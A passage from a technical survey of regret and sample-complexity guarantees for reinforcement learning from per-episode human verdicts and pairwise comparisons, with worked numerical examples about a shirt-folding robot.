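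For a state-action pair that the algorithm has never tried, the bonus is 2. The factor (SAH)^H is there because the value of arriving in a state can be different for every history that leads there, and the bonus has to be large enough for all of them at once. With ordinary rewards, that value depends only on the state and the step. The factor (8NH²)^S covers the many ways value could be spread over the S possible next states. Taking logarithms turns these factors into terms of order H and S.

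The optimistic reward of a trajectory combines the estimate with both bonuses:

min{μ(ŵ·φ(τ)) + √κ β_t u(τ), 1} + ξ(s₁, a₁) + … + ξ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

The cap of 1 applies because the first part stands for a probability. The last step has no transition bonus because the episode ends there.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm adapts UCBVI, an optimistic method for learners that see a reward at every step.

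1. In the first episode, the learner has no data and picks all its actions at random.
2. Before each later episode, it computes the weights ŵ that minimise L.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected optimistic reward, using its estimated transition probabilities. The search covers policies that depend on the whole history.
4. It plays this policy for one episode, then receives the verdict.
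5. It adds φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ to the design matrix, which reduces the reward bonus for similar trajectories.
6. It re-estimates each transition probability as the observed frequency. For pairs it has never tried, it treats all next states as equally likely.

Their theorem states that, with high probability, the regret after N episodes is at most of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^{3/2})]√N + (H + S)HSA

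ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof is the optimism argument of the previous section, with each episode's regret split into an error in the reward and an error in the transitions.

The next table gives the values of the factors that multiply √N for the earlier problem (25 states, 4 actions and 5 steps) with B = 1, again without constants and logarithms.

| Part of the bound | Source of the cost | Value |
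|---|---|---|
| H√((H + S)SA) | learning the transitions | 274 |
| H² | chance variation in the bonuses met during an episode | 25 |
| √(κd)(d³ + B^{3/2}), d = 2 | learning the reward from two features | 29 |
| √(κd)(d³ + B^{3/2}), d = 500 | learning the reward from one feature per state, action and step | 6.3 billion |

The number of features, d, matters most. When ρ is large, the confidence radius β_t is close to ρ³, and ρ grows in proportion to d, so doubling the number of features makes the radius about 8 times as large. With summed scores, doubling the number of unknown rewards makes it only about 1.4 times as large. The theorem gives a meaningful rate if the designer can describe a good fold with two numbers, but it is almost useless if each combination of state, action and step has its own weight.

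The term (H + S)HSA, which is 15,000 in this problem, is a one-time addition to the regret from pairs that the learner has rarely tried. Chatterji and colleagues say the bound has extra factors of H, S and κ compared with ordinary reinforcement learning because each label depends on the whole episode and arrives only at its end.

### A version that a computer can run

Step 3 of the algorithm is the obstacle. In the toy problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a policy has to specify an action at the last of 5 steps for each of 8.1 million combinations of history and current state. With 10 steps, the last step has about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations.

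A second algorithm avoids listing histories, but it needs features that add up over the steps, so that φ(τ) = φ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + φ_H(s_H, a_H). The running score then summarises everything in the past that affects the chance of a thumbs up. The reward bonus is still not a sum over steps, so Chatterji and colleagues replace u(τ) with the sum of the individual steps' uncertainties. This sum is never smaller than u(τ), so the learner remains optimistic.

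Dynamic programming can now find a nearly optimal policy. The learner keeps a table of the best action for each combination of state, running score, reward bonus and transition bonus, with each running total rounded to a narrow interval. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but the table can still be too large to be practical. For 25 states, 5 steps and 1,000 episodes, the prescribed interval widths imply at least 1.7 × 10¹⁵ table entries if the permitted planning error is 0.1 per episode.

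The summed bonus also has a statistical drawback. As in the previous section's folding example, it can make the robot keep repeating an episode whose outcome is already well estimated. To prevent this, the learner plays a pure exploration policy with probability t^(−1/3) in episode t, whatever its estimates. This happens in about 149 of the first 1,000 episodes and 15,000 of the first million.

The forced exploration keeps the summed bonus to at most √(Hλ_max/λ_min) times u(τ), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the design matrix. They measure how much data the learner has about the best- and worst-explored combinations of features. By episode t, λ_max is at most about t. The learner has explored in about 1.5t^(2/3) episodes, so λ_min grows at least as fast as t^(2/3). The factor multiplying u(τ) therefore grows no faster than t^(1/6), which raises the regret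 from order √N to order N^(2/3).

The exploration episodes themselves add about as much regret as the inflated bonuses, which is why the exponent is 1/3. If the learner explored with probability t^(−p), exploration would add regret of order N^(1−p) and the inflated bonuses would add regret of order N^((1+p)/2). The two are equal at p = 1/3. Halving the bound on average regret takes 8 times as many episodes when the bound on total regret grows as N^(2/3), compared with 4 times when it grows as √N.

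To construct the exploration policy, the learner repeatedly finds the combination of features it has explored least, treats that combination as the reward, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to reach it. The learner can compute this artificial reward from the trajectory, so it needs no human labels at this stage. This could be an advantage where people's time is scarcer than the robot's. However, each round takes on the order of S²AH²/ω² episodes, where ω measures how easily policies can reach every combination of features. With ω = 0.1, the 25-state problem needs about 6 million episodes per round, ignoring constants and logarithms.

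These results rest on an *explorability* assumption. Features of different steps must be perpendicular to each other, and for every direction v of length 1, some policy must make the expected value of v·φ(τ) at least ω. This excludes the simplest choice of features, with one entry for each combination of state, action and step, which Chatterji and colleagues give as their first example of a feature vector. Every trajectory has exactly one active entry per step, so raising all the weights for step 1 and lowering all the weights for step 2 by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, and no policy can explore that direction. The direction never affects a label, but a user would have to remove it from the features for the theorem to apply.

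### How large the bonus is in numbers

The figures in this subsection are a separate calculation from the formulas above, not results that Chatterji and colleagues report. Take a tiny problem with d = 2, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, and look at episode 1,000 of 1,000. Suppose that there are two kinds of trajectory, with perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, and that the learner has played each about 500 times. Then

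- ρ = 2 ln 2,004 + 2 ln 20,000 + ½ = 35.5
- β = (2 + 35.5 × (1.41 + 35.5))^{3/2} ≈ 47,600
- u = 1/√(500 + 5.09) ≈ 0.0445
- bonus = √5.09 × 47,600 × 0.0445 ≈ 4,800

The bonus allows for error in an estimated probability, and that error cannot exceed 1. The success rate in 500 verdicts typically differs from the true probability by about 0.02, so the bonus is roughly 200,000 times too large. Even a trajectory repeated in all 1,000 episodes would have a bonus of about 3,400. The cap therefore sets the first part of the optimistic reward to 1 for every trajectory, except any whose feature vector is almost zero.

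The verdicts therefore don't affect what the learner does. Only the transition bonuses can distinguish policies, and they are usually at their cap too. In the 25-state problem, a pair's bonus stays at 2 until the learner has tried the pair about 1,370 times. A run of 1,000 episodes has only 5,000 steps, so at most three of the 100 pairs can reach that count. Every policy that avoids those pairs has an optimistic value of 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, so the learner has to choose among these policies arbitrarily.

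The theorem requires an even smaller δ, 0.05/(6N) for an overall failure probability of 0.05. This raises the bonus in the tiny problem to about 15,500. After 1,000 episodes, the reward part of the regret bound is about 94 million, although regret cannot exceed 1,000. That part stays above N until about 10¹⁸ episodes, so before then the bound does not rule out a learner that fails every time.

The theorem shows that, in principle, one noisy verdict per episode is enough to bring the average regret to zero at a rate of 1/√N, if the verdicts follow the logistic model and the designer has supplied the right features. It does not justify using this particular bonus in a laboratory, because users would have to multiply it by a very small number found by trial and error, and the proof does not cover the scaled bonus.

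### Maximising the hidden score instead

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* avoids history-dependent policies by having the learner try to maximise the expected sum of hidden rewards instead of the probability of a thumbs up. Du and colleagues assume that each state-action pair has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max, and that the probability of a thumbs up is a function μ of the summed rewards. The learner uses the labels only as evidence about the rewards.

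Their algorithm, SegBiTS, can use one verdict for each segment of an episode. With a single segment, it works as follows when the learner knows the transition probabilities:

1. Fit the rewards to the past verdicts by maximum likelihood, with a penalty of strength λ on large rewards.
2. Form the design matrix Σ from the visit counts of past trajectories, starting from αλI. Here α = e^(H·r_max) + e^(−H·r_max) + 2, which is the curvature constant for scores between −H·r_max and H·r_max.
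3. Add Gaussian noise with covariance αν²Σ⁻¹ to the fitted rewards, where ν is a confidence radius that plays the part of β.
4. Find the best policy for the perturbed rewards by dynamic programming, and play it for one episode.

The new goal makes step 4 easy. When the goal is a sum, past rewards do not affect the best next action, so the robot has no reason to take fewer risks when ahead or more when behind. Each set of perturbed rewards then defines an ordinary planning problem that doesn't need a table of running totals.

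Posterior sampling removes the need for forced exploration, which had raised the regret to N^(2/3). As with summed scores, the correlated noise lets the learner plan one step at a time without treating a familiar combination as uncertain. The proof reuses the argument of Efroni and colleagues that random draws are optimistic often enough. The regret is of order √N, times a factor that grows as S³A³H²e^(H·r_max/2). A later section covers the proof that such an exponential factor is unavoidable.

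Sampling a set of weights and planning with a table of running scores may preserve the original goal, but neither paper gives a regret bound for this combination.

SegBiTS has oversized constants too. Suppose a problem has two state-action pairs, 2 steps and r_max = 0.5, so that total scores lie between −1 and 1, and the learner has run 500 episodes on each pair with an overall failure probability of 0.05. For λ = 1, the prescribed noise in the total score of a well-explored trajectory has a standard deviation of about 6,300. The user can choose λ, and λ = 50 reduces this to about 22, but that is still much larger than any real difference between scores, so the robot's choices would be close to random. At this sample size, SegBiTS is hardly more informative than the bonus it replaces, even though it is efficient and has a better rate.

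Du and colleagues also give a version for unknown transitions, SegBiTS-Tran, which plans with the observed transition frequencies and adds a bonus to the perturbed rewards of rarely tried state-action pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list, where d known features describe each state-action pair.

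A bonus for uncertain rewards is hard to use when one label covers many steps. If the learner gives each step its own bonus, data about whole segments may not make the bonuses shrink. A bonus for the whole segment depends on history, so the learner cannot plan one step at a time. Without any reward bonus, the values are no longer optimistic and the usual proof fails. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling several plausible reward models and planning with them, while keeping an ordinary bonus for the transitions. The regret is again of order √N, with the same exponential factor.

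### Why the two regrets cannot be compared

The √N regret of SegBiTS and the N^(2/3) regret of the tractable algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues are in different units, so the smaller exponent does not show that SegBiTS is better. One counts lost thumbs up, at most 1 per episode, while the other counts lost points of hidden score, up to 2H·r_max per episode.

The two measures also compare the learner with different policies. In the example of the robot that may have dropped the shirt, suppose the neater fold is slightly better, so that it adds 2.1 or subtracts 1.9. It then contributes 0.1 on average, compared with 0 for the plain fold. The policy with the highest expected score therefore always tries the neater fold, and has no regret by the measure of Du and colleagues. It earns a thumbs up in 51.3% of episodes. A robot that uses the plain fold when it is ahead and the neater one when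 it is behind earns one in 57.7%. By the measure of Chatterji and colleagues, the robot that always tries the neater fold loses 63 thumbs up in every thousand episodes, however long it runs. By the measure of Du and colleagues, the robot that switches folds loses 0.05 points of hidden score per episode.

The right measure depends on what the verdict is for. If a customer either accepts the shirt or sends it back, the thumbs up is the goal, and a robot that has already dropped the shirt should gamble. If the verdict only roughly indicates quality, and an excellent fold makes up for a poor one, the hidden score is the better target.

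## Regret guarantees when the label compares two episodes

A comparison needs two trajectories, so each round of learning now has two episodes. The learner picks two policies and runs each once, and a person names the better trajectory. In this section N counts rounds, so N rounds take 2N episodes and produce at most N labels. The regret of a round is the average shortfall of the two policies, usually in points of hidden score. (Some papers use the sum, which doubles every bound.)

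### Uncertainty belongs to pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label depends on the two trajectories only through x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′), the difference between their feature vectors. The learner can fit the weights by maximum likelihood as before, with x in place of φ(τ), and add xxᵀ to the design matrix after each label. The uncertainty u(x) then describes a pair of trajectories, because no label measures the score of one trajectory alone.

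In the folding example, the robot can smooth twice, fold twice or do one of each. Every difference between these trajectories is a multiple of (1, −1), so comparisons can only show how much more smoothing is worth than folding. Rewards of 100.9 and 100.1 would produce the same labels as 0.9 and 0.1. This does no harm here because every episode has two actions, so the best policy is the same in both cases.

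Comparing episodes with a larger reward gap can lower total regret because it takes fewer labels, even if each round adds more regret. With rewards of 0.9 for smoothing and 0.1 for folding, smoothing twice beats folding twice with probability 0.83, but beats doing one of each with probability only 0.69. The average of n labels has a typical error of about 0.5/√n, so the robot needs about 9 labels for the first pair and 28 for the second to put the average two typical errors from an even split. Each round adds 0.8 to the regret with the first pair and 0.4 with the second, so the totals are about 7 and 11.

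### Running the greedy policy twice

Suppose the learner runs its greedy policy in both episodes. If neither the policy nor the environment is random, the two trajectories are identical, x is zero, and the label is a coin flip whatever the rewards are. If the cloth sometimes slips, the trajectories differ, but the robot learns only about differences that the slipping produces. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, object to drawing both trajectories from one policy because the trajectories become more alike as the policy becomes more deterministic.

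A learner that knows the best policy should use it for both episodes, because any other choice adds regret. While the learner is still uncertain, it needs two different policies, and both must approach the best policy as the uncertainty shrinks.

### Keeping every policy that could still be best

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, gave one of the first regret bounds for this problem. Their model is the linear one above, with known features for whole trajectories. The features need not add up over the steps, so the best policy may depend on history. When the learner knows the transitions, each round works as follows:

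1. Fit the weights ŵ to the past comparisons.
2. Keep a policy π on the list of candidates if (φ_π − φ_π′)·ŵ + γ u(φ_π − φ_π′) ≥ 0 for every other policy π′. Here φ_π is the expected feature vector under π, and γ is a confidence radius. A policy leaves the list only if another one beats it by more than the margin of error.
3. Among the remaining policies, find the two whose difference has the highest uncertainty.
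4. Run each of them once, receive the label and update the design matrix.

Optimism determines which policies stay on the list. The choice among them depends only on uncertainty, not on estimated score.

The proof resembles the one for summed scores. Suppose that the estimated difference between any two policies is wrong by at most γu, where u is the uncertainty of that pair. Then the best policy π* never leaves the list. Any other policy π on the list trails π* by at most γu in estimated value, and so by at most 2γu in true value, where u is now the uncertainty of the pair (π, π*). The learner ran the most uncertain pair on the list, so u is at most the uncertainty of that pair. The regret of the round is therefore at most 2γ times the uncertainty of the pair it ran, and the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of these uncertainties over all rounds.

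In the folding example, all three policies start on the list, and the robot compares smoothing twice with folding twice. Once it has enough data to establish that smoothing is worth more, it removes the other two policies together. It then runs the best policy against itself, which adds no regret but produces useless labels.

The resulting bound is of order κd√N, where d is the number of features. The curvature constant κ now covers differences between scores, which span twice the range of the scores. In the tiny problem of the previous section, with two features and scores between −1 and 1, κ rises from 5.1 to 9.5. With the published constants, the bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 5 million rounds, which is far too many to run in a laboratory but far fewer than the bound of Chatterji and colleagues requires.

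For unknown transitions, the learner adds the transition bonuses of Chatterji and colleagues to both policies. The theorem gives a regret of order (κd + H²√(SAd) + HS√(AHd))√N. For 25 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and two features, the factor multiplying √N is about 1,160. (The abstract of the paper prints a different formula, which would make it 95.)

### Beyond linear scores

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) use the same design without assuming a hidden score. Their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning, requires only that the true probability of preferring τ to τ′ belong to a known class of functions and the true transitions to a known class of models.

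The learner fits the preference function by least squares and keeps every function in the class whose predictions for past pairs are close to the fitted ones. The bonus for a new pair is the largest difference between the remaining functions' predictions for it. The learner treats the transitions similarly. It keeps a policy as a candidate if the policy's predicted chance of beating each other policy, plus the bonuses, is at least one half. It then runs the pair of candidates with the largest total bonus.

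A general class has no design matrix, so the proof replaces the elliptical potential lemma with the *eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest list of pairs in which every pair can still surprise the learner, meaning that two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but differ noticeably on the next. For linear functions of d features it is about d, up to a logarithm. The regret is at most of order

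√(d_P H N ln C_P) + √(d_T N ln C_T)

where d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and C_P and C_T count the functions needed to approximate each class. Here regret measures how far the chance of beating the best policy falls short of one half. In the linear case, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this one except for a factor of √H in the transition term.

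That near-optimality applies when the preference probability itself is linear in the features. For a logistic curve, the bound on the eluder dimension contains the square of the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. If score differences reach 5, this square is about 1,400.

The same algorithm also works when each episode receives one binary label. The learner replaces the preference function with the probability of a thumbs up, and the regret bound has the same form. The logistic model of Chatterji and colleagues is a special case of this setting.

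Chen and colleagues also show how to use any comparison algorithm when only verdicts are available. The learner runs both policies and collects a verdict on each trajectory. If the verdicts differ, it reports the trajectory with the thumbs up as the winner, and if they agree, it flips a coin. For trajectories with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the first wins with probability (0.9 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.65. With this conversion, lower bounds for verdicts imply lower bounds for comparisons.

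Neither algorithm is practical. As Wu and Sun point out, dynamic programming cannot find the most uncertain pair of policies, and the list can be exponentially long even in a problem with few states.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) argue in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs little new theory when the feedback consists of comparisons. They place an interface between the person and an existing algorithm that expects numerical rewards.

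The interface first runs a random policy once and stores the trajectory τ₀. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory τ, the interface checks whether all the reward models that fit the data give roughly the same difference in reward between τ and τ₀. If they do, it returns that difference without requesting any human labels. Otherwise it requests m comparisons of τ with τ₀ and applies the inverse of the logistic function to the fraction that τ wins. For example, if τ wins 73% of them, it returns a score of 1.

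An algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards can find a policy within ε of the best, using as many episodes as it would with true rewards. It needs on the order of κ²D²/g² labels, where D is the eluder dimension of the reward class and g is the error that the algorithm tolerates. The number of labels does not grow with the number of episodes. This guarantee covers only the final policy, and regret during learning depends on the algorithm.

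The reduction achieves less for whole-episode labels than the paper's title suggests. The interface returns one number per trajectory, so the algorithm that uses it must already be able to learn from one score per episode. Learning from episode comparisons therefore reduces to the summed-score problem, which has its own difficulties. Wang and colleagues' result for standard algorithms in problems with few states uses comparisons of single state-action pairs.

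Comparing every trajectory with the fixed trajectory τ₀ also wastes labels. Suppose τ₀ scores 0 and the robot has to find the better of two good trajectories, which score 4 and 5. They beat τ₀ with probabilities of 0.982 and 0.993, and separating these by two standard errors takes about 1,500 labels. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins with probability 0.73, and distinguishing that from an even split takes about 19 labels. The theorem's m is even larger, at about 17 million before constants for 5 steps, a reward tolerance of 0.1 and an eluder dimension of 2. The theorem also treats repeated answers about the same pair as independent. Wang and colleagues doubt a similar assumption for rankings of many copies of two items, because one person is unlikely to judge each copy independently.

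P-OMLE, a specialised method, has a regret bound of order √N for many problems. It still compares each new episode with τ₀, so the learner needs only one new episode per reward label. It applies the optimism of the earlier sections by choosing the policy with the greatest possible advantage over τ₀ under any model that fits the data.

### Where the reduction stops

The interface works only if the curve that links scores to labels is known and its slope is never zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if either condition fails.

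Suppose a poor fold scores 0, a plain fold scores r and a neat fold scores 1. One policy always produces a plain fold, so its value is r. Another produces a neat or a poor fold with equal probability, so its value is 0.5. If the judge always names the better fold, the labels reveal the order of the three folds but not the size of r, so the learner cannot find out which policy is better, however many labels it collects. If the judge makes mistakes, and makes them more often when two folds are close in score, the learner can estimate r from how often they occur, provided it knows how the error rate depends on the difference in score.

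People's preferences may also not fit any score. If fold A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, no list of scores produces these probabilities. In such cases, Wang and colleagues aim for a *von Neumann winner*, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half the time against every other. In this cycle, picking each fold with probability 1/3 wins half the time against each. Such a policy always exists, so Chen and colleagues' algorithm can handle these preferences too.

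To find a von Neumann winner, a policy that is preferred to any other at least half the time, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a two-player game. Each player controls a copy of the environment, and the comparison decides who wins. If the preference depends only on the final states, both players can run existing algorithms for rewards that an opponent chooses. If it depends on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use an optimistic method.

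### Comparing a new policy with the previous one

Wu and Sun replace the search for an uncertain pair with random noise. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. Before each round, the learner adds correlated Gaussian noise to its estimated reward weights, as in the sampling methods for summed scores, and adds noise to its estimates of future value. It then compares the best policy under these noisy estimates with the previous round's policy.

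Using the previous policy as a moving benchmark avoids the flat part of the curve where a poor τ₀ would put good trajectories. It also simplifies the proof, which only has to bound the regret of the new policies because each policy appears once as the new one and once as the old one. The old policy does not depend on the fresh noise, so the earlier argument that random draws are optimistic often enough still works.

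The learner also draws two reward models at random and requests a label for a pair only if their expected disagreement about it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is N^(−p), with p at most ½, the regret grows as N^(1−p) and the number of labels as N^(2p). For a million rounds, p = ½ gives a regret of order 1,000 from about a million labels, while p = ¼ gives a regret of order 32,000 from about 1,000 labels. These figures leave out every factor except N. No algorithm can improve on this tradeoff in its dependence on N.

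This was the first method for comparisons with both a polynomial running time and a worst-case regret that grows more slowly than N. However, the main term of its regret bound contains d³, and a term that does not grow with N contains d^(17/2)H^(11/2), which is about 7 × 10²⁰ for d = 100 features and H = 5 steps.

Two later papers extend the idea to richer models, and both seek regret bounds. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, use posterior sampling over functions that predict the reward still to come from each state and action. They too compare the new policy with the previous one, and they obtain regret of order √N on average over a known prior distribution. For simplicity, the main analysis assumes the transitions are known. It also requires *completeness*, which means that working back one step from any function in the class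 must give another function in the class. Posterior sampling needs an enlarged class, and Feng and Fu acknowledge that regret may then be linear even for a finite class.

Their bound is proportional to κ, which they incorrectly put at 2 for the logistic curve. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, κ is 150 for 5 steps by Wu and Sun's formula.

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) replaces the list of features with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. Rewards and transitions only have to vary smoothly with respect to the kernel. In each round, the learner makes two independent random draws and runs the best policy for each. The two policies differ widely while data are scarce and should converge as data accumulate.

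The regret grows more slowly than N for every kernel in a widely used family, and the running time is polynomial. The rate depends on a smoothness parameter b, which is larger when the functions are smoother and have fewer variables. The exponent of N is at most 1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)), which approaches ½ for very smooth functions. For b = 2 it is 11/12, so halving the bound on average regret takes 4,096 times as many rounds. It is still unknown whether any method can achieve the best possible rate. The known way to do so for ordinary rewards is to divide the space into small regions. Pavlovic and colleagues explain that this fails here because the learner cannot determine in advance which regions a trajectory will cross.

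### Regret or only the final policy

A learner judged on regret has to run good policies most of the time, while one judged only on its final policy can run terrible ones as long as the labels are informative. A regret guarantee implies a version of the final-policy guarantee, but the reverse does not hold. A learner with regret c√N over N episodes can pick one of its past policies at random as its final policy, and the expected shortfall is c/√N.

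Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limiting regret from finding a good final policy. Their method draws random reward weights, passes them to any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compares the resulting policy with the previous one. The learner centres the draws on its current estimate to limit regret, or on zero to find a good final policy. With draws centred on zero, the estimate has no influence on what the learner tries. It explores purely in the directions it knows least, and its regret may grow linearly.

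The regret of the first version is of order √(κd³N). It grows with d^(3/2) rather than the d³ of Wu and Sun, a thousandfold reduction in that factor for 100 features, and the bound doesn't require linear transitions. The factor √(κd³) is also smaller than the κd of Dueling RL whenever κ exceeds d. However, regret here counts only the policies that the learner compares, so it excludes the extra unlabelled episodes that the standard algorithm runs. The algorithm may need many of these in every round, which is acceptable in a simulator but burdensome on a robot.

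In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) have the learner collect all its trajectories before it asks for any comparisons. The trajectories are varied enough to identify any reward in the model, so a second judge with different tastes could label the same set. The learner does not exploit during collection because it has no information yet about what the person wants. The guarantee covers only the final policy.

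The next table gives Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' comparison of the bounds for reaching a policy within ε of the best. The last two columns show the factor multiplying 1/ε² for 25 states, 4 actions and κ = 150, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Bound | 2 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, Wang and colleagues | κ²d³/ε² | 180,000 | 22.5 billion |
| Trajectories first, Zhan and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | 95,000 | 225 million |
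| Draws centred on zero, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | κd³/ε² | 1,200 | 150 million |

Zhan and colleagues' method has the best dependence on d, but like the optimistic methods, it requires a maximisation that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Waiting for a person to answer after every round slows the learner. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that collects pairs without labels until the determinant of the design matrix has grown by a chosen factor, then requests labels for the whole batch. With two features and a factor of 2, the algorithm uses about 18 batches in 1,000 rounds, and several people can label a batch at once.

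The algorithm then uses experimental design to decide which pairs in the batch to label. It repeatedly picks the pair that would raise the determinant most, and stops when the chosen labels are as informative as one label for every pair. In the folding example, comparing smoothing twice with folding twice adds four times as much to the matrix as comparing smoothing twice with one of each. The earlier ratio was only about 3 (28 labels against 9) because it accounted for the flattening of the logistic curve, which the matrix ignores. Labelling only the chosen pairs raises the regret bound by no more than a constant factor. In the worst case the learner still needs about N labels for a regret of order √N, so it can use fewer labels only if the batch contains redundant pairs.

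Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with comparisons generated from the known reward. Over 10 runs, their sampling methods performed about as well as a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. The version with experimental design scored highest and used far fewer labels than the others. All the preference-based learners sampled their rewards, so the experiment supports using experimental design to choose pairs but does not test whether sampling beats a greedy learner.

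## Proofs of what fails: separate reward fitting and unavoidable costs

Most of the guarantees so far assume a simple reward, usually a weighted sum of known features. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and lets the reward model be any function in a given class. The learner has too many states to list and sees one score per episode. The paper gives an algorithm that works in this setting and shows that a more obvious one can fail forever. It also proves that some problems become intractable when the learner gets a single score per episode instead of a reward at every step.

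### Coverability

A robot that sees the cloth through a camera may never see the same image twice, so counting states says little about how hard its task is. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a better measure, *coverability*. Let d(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. Suppose someone who knows the environment picks a distribution μ over state-action pairs for each step, trying to give every pair a fair share of whatever probability some policy could give it. The coverability coefficient is

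C_cov = the smallest achievable value of max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where the maximum runs over all policies, steps and pairs.

In the toy problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a uniform μ gives each state-action pair probability 1/30, so C_cov is at most 30. Suppose the robot instead sees camera images that depend only on which of 10 arrangements the cloth is in and on random lighting. There may be billions of possible images, but C_cov is still at most 30, because we can define μ by picking an arrangement and an action uniformly and then drawing an image of that arrangement. The learner doesn't need to know μ.

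Xie and colleagues used this measure to analyse GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm for learners that see a reward at every step. GOLF uses *value functions*, which estimate the total reward still to come after each action in each state. It keeps every value function that fits the data well enough and follows the one that predicts the highest total. If the total reward of an episode is between 0 and 1, GOLF's regret is of order H√(C_cov d N), where d measures the size of the function class, roughly its number of adjustable parameters.

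### Choosing the value function and the reward model together

GOLF tests a value function with the *Bellman equation*, by which the value of an action equals its reward plus the expected value of the best action in the next state. This test needs a reward for each step. A learner with one label per episode has to get these rewards from a reward model, and Chen, Jia and colleagues choose the reward model R and the value function f together. Their learner maximises

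λ f(s₁) − (Bellman error of f under R) − (label error of R)

Here f(s₁) is the highest total f predicts from the starting state. The label error is the sum of squared differences between the labels and the totals R predicts. The Bellman error is the sum of squared violations of the Bellman equation, with R supplying the rewards. Even the correct value function appears to violate the equation when the next state is random, so the learner subtracts the smallest error that any function in a comparison class achieves. With a larger λ, the learner puts more weight on a high prediction and less on a close fit.

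The learner then runs H episodes, following the new policy for the first h steps of episode h and a fixed policy for the rest. Chen, Jia and colleagues call the fixed policy a reference policy, but it can be any policy, and the learner is not penalised for departing from it. The learner needs these combined policies because coverability describes single steps while a label describes a whole episode. Two combined policies that switch one step apart behave identically until the earlier switch, so the difference between their expected total rewards depends on the one extra step of the new policy and where it leads. The learner can use these differences to check the reward model step by step.

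The algorithm needs on the order of C_cov d H³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. With C_cov = 30, d = 10, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 3.75 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. GOLF needs about 750,000 when every reward is observed, so having only a single label per episode multiplies the number of episodes by H. The theorem assumes that the function classes contain the true reward and value functions and that they are complete for every candidate reward model, as in the work of Feng and Fu.

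This guarantee covers only the final policy. Only one episode in H follows the new policy to the end, so regret can grow linearly if the fixed policy is poor. Chen, Jia and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for environments with deterministic transitions. There, the reward for a step is exactly the value before it minus the value after it, so a value function alone can predict the label. The learner needs neither a separate reward model nor partial copies. The theorem bounds its average shortfall over all episodes, though with H⁴ in place of H³.

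When the labels are comparisons, the learner compares each partial copy with the fixed policy and fits the rewards with a logistic loss. The bound is of the same order as for scores, but the proof contains a factor of 4e^(2b)/b², where b is the steepness of the preference curve. This factor is about 30 for b = 1 and 3,500 for b = 5.

### How a fitted reward model can trap the learner

The usual pipeline for learning from human labels fits a reward model, then gives it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were the true reward. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that this can fail in a problem with only two steps, even if the labels have no noise and the algorithm is optimistic.

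In terms of the folding robot, suppose that the first step is always to smooth the cloth and the second is to fold the shirt in halves or in thirds. The learner considers two reward models:

| Reward model | Smoothing | Halves | Thirds | Total with halves | Total with thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both models predict 0.39 for an episode that ends with a fold in thirds. Only a fold in halves can distinguish them.

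Before each episode, the learner fits a reward model by least squares, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and runs one round of GOLF. The learner has four value functions to choose from. The last column shows the squared violations of the Bellman equation that each thirds episode adds when the false model supplies the rewards.

| Value function | Before smoothing | Halves | Thirds | Violation per episode |
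|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0 |

(The paper misprints the violations for B, but this does not affect the argument.)

At the start the learner has no data, so all four functions are available. C predicts the highest total, so the learner follows C's best action and folds in thirds. The resulting label of 0.39 fits both reward models equally well. If least squares returns the false one, the learner takes the reward for smoothing to be 0.00 and the reward for thirds to be 0.39. Measured against these rewards, the correct function, A, is wrong by 0.20 at each step.

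If GOLF tolerates a total violation of 1, it discards A after 13 episodes and both B and C after 26. C has the highest prediction until it is discarded, and then only D is left. The robot folds in thirds under both C and D, so it never folds in halves and loses 0.01 per episode however long it runs. No number of episodes is enough to reach an accuracy finer than 0.01.

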